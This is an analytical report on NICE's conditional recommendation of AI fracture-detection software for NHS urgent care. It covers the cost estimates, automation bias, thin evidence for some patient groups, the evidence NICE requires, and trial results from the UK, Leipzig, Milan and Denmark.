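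These are modelled estimates, not counts of visits or referrals in hospitals that had adopted the software. The team took its NHS service-use data from a London trust, but its accuracy figures came from what *Early budget impact analysis of AI* calls "US literature". The source of the accuracy figures matters because the saving depended largely on accuracy with and without AI, according to *Budget Impact Analysis of AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in the NHS*, a blog post by Hardian Health, the consultancy that worked on the analysis with BoneView's maker, Gleamer.

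The estimate looks optimistic compared with the reader studies. It implies about 33 fewer return visits per 1,000 X-rays, but the accuracy figures from Duron and FRACT-AI suggested only 8 to 26 fewer missed fractures per 1,000 patients, and not every missed fracture leads to a return visit.

The saving estimated by Hardian Health and its partners works out at only about £5.50 per X-ray, less than a hundredth of the EAG's £616 per patient. One reason for the gap is that they looked only one year ahead and left out treatment costs, so they did not count the lifetime cost of hip surgery. If savings are this small, the licence fee and set-up costs could determine whether a hospital gains anything.

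### Why NICE called the clinical risk low

NICE considered the clinical risk low because clinicians still make the treatment decisions, and the definitive report can catch a fracture that both the clinician and the software missed.

This safeguard is incomplete. A patient may be walking on a broken bone until the definitive report arrives. Some centres send an X-ray for a definitive report only if the first reader found no fracture, so nobody there would routinely recheck a false alarm that the software had contributed to.

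Experts also worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. They told the EAG that junior staff might give the software more weight than senior staff would, and that people might rely on it when busy. The Society of Radiographers had heard from hospitals that more experienced staff seemed more confident about overruling the AI. Over time, staff who rely on the software could also become worse at reading X-rays themselves, which would be a problem if a hospital later stopped using it.

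Another concern was that staff might look less carefully for conditions other than fractures. The Society said that AI may not assess infection, foreign bodies or primary bone tumours, for example, although BoneView does look for bone lesions. A clinician who takes a clear result from the software to mean that the whole X-ray is normal could miss any of these.

As the main safeguard, the committee proposed that staff read the X-ray before they look at the AI result, so that they have an independent opinion to compare with it. Staff are most likely to skip this step on a busy shift, when experts expected over-reliance on the software to be worst.

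NICE requires a local protocol for disagreements with the software. The EAG also wanted training to encourage clinical judgement, partly because the software probably applies the same confidence threshold to every type of fracture. A doctor might reasonably want a lower threshold for a scaphoid fracture, because missing one can cause lasting harm. The EAG was unsure how using AI would affect legal liability for a missed fracture.

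Patient experts welcomed the prospect of fewer missed fractures but said that some people may distrust AI if they think it is replacing a person. The Society of Radiographers asked for resources to help staff explain the software, so that patients could give informed consent.

### Patients for whom the evidence is thin

Children's bones vary widely in appearance, which makes fractures harder to identify. A clinical expert was suspicious of one study in which unaided readers did better on children than on adults, and thought the choice of cases or readers might have biased it.

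No study gave results for people who are frail or have conditions that affect the bones, such as osteoporosis, osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease) or cancer that has spread to bone. The Society of Radiographers noted that Paget's disease, which changes the structure of bone, is relatively common among men in northern England, so a product's accuracy may vary by region. NICE tells clinicians to check that a product is suitable for each patient, because a false all-clear could lead them to miss a fracture.

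Experts also warned that people from ethnic minorities and people of low socioeconomic status may be under-represented in the X-rays companies used to train the software. NICE asks clinicians to take this into account, but without accuracy figures for these groups, they have little way of knowing how far to discount a result.

One patient expert also feared that access would be unequal because small rural units would not get the software. The committee replied that AI could reduce differences between centres by giving less experienced staff a consistent second opinion. The Society of Radiographers saw a similar benefit for people who arrive at night or at weekends, but argued that the NHS would not need the software if it funded hot reporting around the clock.

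### The EAG's doubt and the committee's decision

The EAG doubted that finding more fractures would necessarily help patients, since many of the extra ones may be subtle fractures that need no change in treatment. If so, sensitivity could rise without patients recovering faster, and some might get an unnecessary cast and clinic appointment.

The committee did not have evidence to settle this. It approved the four products for conditional use because they seemed able to improve detection without causing more false alarms, could plausibly be cost effective and posed a low clinical risk while companies collected better data. It wanted the new evidence to measure changes in treatment, among other things.

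## The evidence NICE asked for and the studies in real use

NICE published its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* (2025) on the same day as the guidance. The plan lists the essential evidence that companies must provide before the committee can recommend routine use, and the supporting evidence that would strengthen a company's case.

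As essential evidence, companies must show how accurately the staff who read X-rays in NHS urgent care diagnose fractures with the software. They must also show the outcomes of those diagnoses, including whether patients suffer less harm from missed fractures and whether hospitals order fewer extra scans and refer fewer patients to fracture clinics. The supporting evidence covers set-up costs and results for particular groups, such as children, ethnic minorities and people with conditions that weaken bone.

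In January 2025 NICE rated the evidence on accuracy as available for BoneView and limited for RBfracture, TechCare Alert and Rayvolve. It knew of ongoing studies of every product except Rayvolve. None of the four had any evidence on set-up costs.

NICE prefers randomised controlled trials for comparing outcomes when they can answer the question, but it suggested a concordance study for accuracy and a before-and-after study for outcomes.

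### The concordance study

A concordance study measures how far different methods agree. Emergency centres would collect X-rays as patients come in and anonymise them. Each case would receive a diagnosis from a clinician using the software, a clinician working without it, and a reference standard. Readers would see the clinical information available when the X-ray was taken, which would remove one of the main weaknesses of the earlier reader studies. Ideally, researchers would allocate cases to readers at random. FRACT-AI only partly fits this design, because it used stored X-rays, half with fractures and half without.

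NICE considers a panel of experts the ideal reference standard. The experts would read every case without AI and agree on a diagnosis, so the software could not influence the answer it is judged against. A panel takes a lot of specialist time, though, and even experts cannot see a fracture that does not show on the X-ray.

Arbitration takes less expert time, because the experts look only at cases where the software and the unaided clinician disagree. If both miss the same fracture, no expert checks the X-ray, so the error goes unnoticed. NICE warns that companies using this method may need another source of sensitivity and specificity data, which any future economic model will require.

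Researchers could also follow patients to check whether the first diagnosis was correct, which may reveal fractures that were not visible at the start. But patients do not all get the same checks. Those in a cast go back to a clinic, but those sent home with a "sprain" may never return. If one of them had a small fracture that healed unnoticed, the first reading is counted as a correct all-clear. This problem, known as differential verification bias, can make the first reading look more accurate than it was. The length of follow-up also has to vary with the injury.

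### Checks for automation bias

NICE wants companies to record how the software performs on its own, even though the NHS would not use it that way. The accuracy of a clinician using AI depends on both the clinician and the software, and may change after staff training or a software update. Results for the software alone help researchers tell which of the two has changed.

The software's detection rate on its own is the minimum that staff using it should reach. Suppose the software detects 85% of fractures alone and staff using it detect 92%. If the staff figure drops to 85% a year later and the software's stays the same, staff may have begun to accept whatever the software shows.

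NICE suggests that hospitals track how often staff and software disagree once a product is in use, to check whether staff are relying on it too much. A falling rate is hard to interpret by itself, because staff may have learned from the software or an update may have improved it. Over-reliance becomes a more likely explanation if disagreement falls but accuracy does not rise.

Companies should also count the X-rays that the software cannot process and give the reasons. Otherwise, a product that rejects difficult images could look more accurate than one that analyses them all. The rejected X-rays could also help to show whether staff rely too much on the software. If staff read them less accurately than they read similar X-rays before the software was introduced, they may have lost some skill.

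### The before-and-after study

NICE suggests comparing outcomes before and after a hospital introduces the software, ideally at several centres. Injuries vary with the seasons and staff change, so recalls might fall for reasons unrelated to AI. NICE therefore recommends collecting the same data at a centre that has not adopted the software. If recalls fell from 5% to 4% at a hospital with AI and from 5% to 4.5% at one without it, only about half of the improvement could be due to the software.

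The study should count recalls after the definitive report, injuries that worsen while patients wait for it, and unnecessary referrals to fracture clinics. It should also record how often other conditions go undetected and what hospitals spend on installation, training and updates. National NHS datasets hold some of this information, but researchers would have to link them to each other and to the study's own records.

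### Reporting duties and expected barriers

The companies had six months from publication, until mid-July 2025, to confirm their data collection agreements. They must report every year and tell NICE as soon as possible about new safety concerns, serious risks to data collection, or product changes that affect the research.

A company that is running late can ask for an extension. NICE can withdraw the guidance if data collection is delayed or looks unlikely to fill the gaps. In the plan, NICE states that it "will withdraw the guidance" if companies do not meet their reporting duties, but in the recommendations it says only that it "may".

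NICE expected funding for both the research and the software to be a barrier. It also expected a shortage of people to collect data, extra work for clinicians, and differences between centres in how they work and how well their staff read X-rays. Since the companies are responsible for the studies, a product that works well could still lose its place in the NHS if its maker fails to organise one.

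### SAMURAI-Fracture

The closest match to NICE's request for data on outcomes is SAMURAI-Fracture, a randomised trial of RBfracture in emergency departments and minor injuries units in the Thames Valley. Novak, Vaz and colleagues (2026) describe the plan in *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*. Four NHS trusts form three clusters: Oxford University Hospitals with Oxford Health, Royal Berkshire, and Buckinghamshire Healthcare. For six months, each cluster has the software on one month and off the next. The starting state is randomised, with at least one cluster starting with the software on and at least one with it off.

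The trial aims to include 45,000 patients aged two and over. Its main outcome is the share of patients who have an unnecessary NHS contact because of a wrong diagnosis, such as a repeat visit for a missed fracture or a fracture clinic appointment for someone without one. The researchers expect a rate of 5.5% without AI and designed the trial to detect a fall to 4.0%, or 15 fewer patients per 1,000. In the budget model by Gregory and colleagues, AI reduces return visits and clinic referrals by a combined total of about 65 per 1,000 X-rays. That reduction is larger than the trial's entire expected rate without AI, 55 per 1,000 patients, although the two count somewhat different patients and contacts.

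The trial's main strength is that each hospital is compared with itself, with the software on and with it off, so lasting differences in staffing or reporting speed should not distort the result. In any month, some sites have the software on while others have it off, which helps separate its effect from seasonal effects such as icy weather in January.

Randomisation adds much less with only three clusters, because only six assignments of the starting states are permitted. The large number of patients does not solve this, since people treated at the same hospital share its staff and procedures. If patients were independent, about 3,150 in each group would be enough to detect the expected difference. The target of 45,000 is well above that, but three clusters give little information about how much the effect varies between hospitals. All four trusts also belong to the same imaging network,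 so the software may be harder to integrate at hospitals with other systems.

Staff might learn from the software during an "on" month and read X-rays better in the next "off" month, which would make its effect look smaller. The researchers will adjust for this in their statistical model. Six months is probably too short to show whether staff gradually lose skill, and the 30-day follow-up will miss later complications. Only about 30 patients at each site will complete a quality-of-life questionnaire, so the trial will provide little evidence about recovery.

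The reference standard is a more serious weakness. The trial uses the routine definitive report, and the specialists who write it can see the software's output when it is on. If the software and the first reader miss a fracture, and the software's negative result leads the specialist to miss it too, no one recalls the patient and the trial does not count an error. This could make the months with the software on look better than they were. No independent panel will check disputed cases.

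Sources also differ on who funded the trial. ISRCTN's *Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department* (2026), the trial's register entry, names Radiobotics. Oxford University Hospitals' *UK's first randomised controlled trial of AI-assisted fracture detection in ED launched* (2025) says the work was commissioned and funded by SBRI Healthcare, a programme that supports new technology for the NHS. Radiobotics' chief clinical and scientific officer co-wrote the protocol. The statistician who analyses the data will not know in which months the software was on.

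Recruitment began in January 2026, and the protocol, published in August, described it as still under way. The register gives 31 December 2026 as the completion date and lists no results. The team expects to publish its main paper within 12 months of completion, so the findings may not appear until late 2027.

### Results from Leipzig, Milan and Denmark

Hospitals elsewhere in Europe have already reported results from using these or closely related products on patients. The table shows those from a children's emergency department in Leipzig and an orthopaedic hospital in Milan. None of the differences is statistically significant.

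| Hospital | Outcome | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | Diagnosis corrected the next day | 35 of 405 (8.6%) | 15 of 262 (5.7%) |
| Leipzig | Treatment changed as a result | 8 of 405 (2.0%) | 1 of 262 (0.4%) |
| Milan | Patient recalled | 31 of 13,813 (0.22%) | 27 of 14,842 (0.18%) |
| Milan | Recalled for a missed fracture | 16 of 13,813 (0.12%) | 13 of 14,842 (0.09%) |
| Milan | Treatment changed as a result | 9 of 13,813 (0.07%) | 7 of 14,842 (0.05%) |

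*Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* (Deffaa, Pape and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in Leipzig of TechCare Kids, made by Milvue, the company behind TechCare Alert. From April to September 2025, junior doctors in paediatric surgery had the software every second day during evening and night shifts. At least two paediatric radiologists reviewed every X-ray the next day. Corrections fell by about a third with the software, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 63% reduction to a 19% increase, or from 54 fewer corrections per 1,000 children to 16 more.

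Only 44% of eligible families took part. Server and network failures took the software offline on about 16 days, and the researchers counted children seen on those days as part of the group without AI. Length of stay and requests for senior advice barely changed. Deffaa's team doubted that a larger trial would be worth the effort in a hospital like theirs, where errors that alter treatment are already rare.

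The Leipzig doctors had between three months and four years of experience, like many first readers in the NHS, but they also had rapid specialist review. An NHS centre that waits days for a definitive report may benefit more from preventing an error, because the patient would otherwise go longer without the right treatment.

The Milan results apply less well to the NHS. *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs* (Albano, Vignati and colleagues, 2026) compared night shifts in the five months before BoneView arrived in February 2025 with those in the five months after. On these shifts, orthopaedic specialists with 5 to 30 years' experience read X-rays without a radiologist on site. Recalls were so rare that even a very effective product could have prevented only about two per 1,000 patients. SAMURAI-Fracture's expected rate of unnecessary contacts is 25 times as high, though it counts more types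 of contact.

The team had no comparison hospital, and the earlier period covered autumn and winter while the later one covered spring and early summer. The radiologists who checked the X-rays each morning could also see BoneView's marks. Three patients had to return for more X-rays after BoneView highlighted a suspicious area, compared with none in the earlier period. So the software may also cause some recalls, which could hide part of its benefit.

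A Danish study more closely matches NHS staffing. In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026) studied RBfracture at two emergency departments where doctors, trauma nurses, medical students and chiropractic staff read the X-rays first. They compared February 2023, before the departments had the software, with February 2024, when it ran from 3 pm to 8 am, and February 2025, when it ran all day. The number of patients whose treatment changed after specialist review did not differ significantly between the three months.

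One possible reason is that staff did not always use the software. Of the 56 who answered a survey, 38 read X-rays daily but only 17 used the software daily. Results took an average of 8 minutes to appear, and as long as 23, partly because staff had to close and reopen an image to see them. Delay was the most common reason for not using the software. The small time savings measured in reader studies matter little if a nurse has to wait several minutes for the result.

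The survey also gives some evidence about over-reliance on the software. Of the 56 respondents, 54 felt more confident when it marked a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident ruling one out when it found nothing. Staff there seem unlikely to treat a negative result as proof that a patient is fine, but they may be more willing to accept a false alarm.

### Unfinished and missing studies

The papers for NICE's September 2024 committee meeting listed five NHS data collections on RBfracture, due to finish between late 2024 and late 2025. According to NICE, they would cover missed fractures, CT scans, unnecessary clinic referrals and time saved, all relevant to the essential evidence. NICE did not name the hospitals, and no published results can be traced to the five. Oxford University Hospitals' announcement of SAMURAI-Fracture mentioned "small-scale studies" suggesting that RBfracture could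 cut missed fractures by up to 86%, but did not name the studies or give patient numbers. "Up to" implies that this was the best result, so it is a poor guide to what a typical hospital should expect.

The same papers listed a British study of BoneView in children, due to finish in August 2026. No results have appeared from it either. It is probably the Great Ormond Street Hospital study described in MedPath's *Testing an artificial intelligence tool for childhood fracture detection on X-rays*, a copy of a register entry that lists the study as ongoing. That study plans to recruit 40 readers, including emergency doctors, orthopaedic surgeons, radiologists and reporting radiographers. It covers only otherwise healthy children, so it cannot provide the missing evidence on conditions such as brittle bone disease.

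The Leipzig study is the closest available evidence on TechCare Alert in live use, but it tested a different Milvue product in a German hospital. NICE's plan mentions an ongoing study of TechCare Alert without naming it. The plan listed no ongoing study of Rayvolve, and no NHS study of it has been published since. Unless AZmed has begun one privately, Rayvolve is the product most at risk of reaching the review without the essential evidence.

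NHS doctors have started to publish their own evaluations. Al Hajaj, Soliman and colleagues (2026) reviewed patient records in *From subtle breaks to missed diagnoses*, a retrospective study led from Kettering General Hospital. Such studies can add to the evidence on accuracy, but they cannot replace the prospective data on outcomes that NICE wants.

### NHS use and the coming review

There is no public count of the NHS centres using the four products. Novak and colleagues write that many fracture detection tools are already in use in hospitals in the UK and elsewhere, without giving a number. *Artificial intelligence in virtual fracture clinics*, a systematic review, describes several as "progressing through NHS implementation pathways", which could mean anything from a pilot to routine use. It is therefore hard to say how many patients the conditional recommendation has affected, or how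 many hospitals would have to change their practice if NICE withdrew it.

NICE has not announced a review date or an extension of the evidence period. Its overview page says that it last reviewed the guidance on 14 January 2025 and will do so again if new evidence is likely to change the recommendations (NICE, 2025). The page does not say whether the companies confirmed their data agreements on time. SAMURAI-Fracture is due to finish two weeks before the two-year evidence period ends, which leaves almost no time to analyse its data. Radiobotics may therefore have to ask for an extension or submit its evidence without the full results of its main NHS trial.
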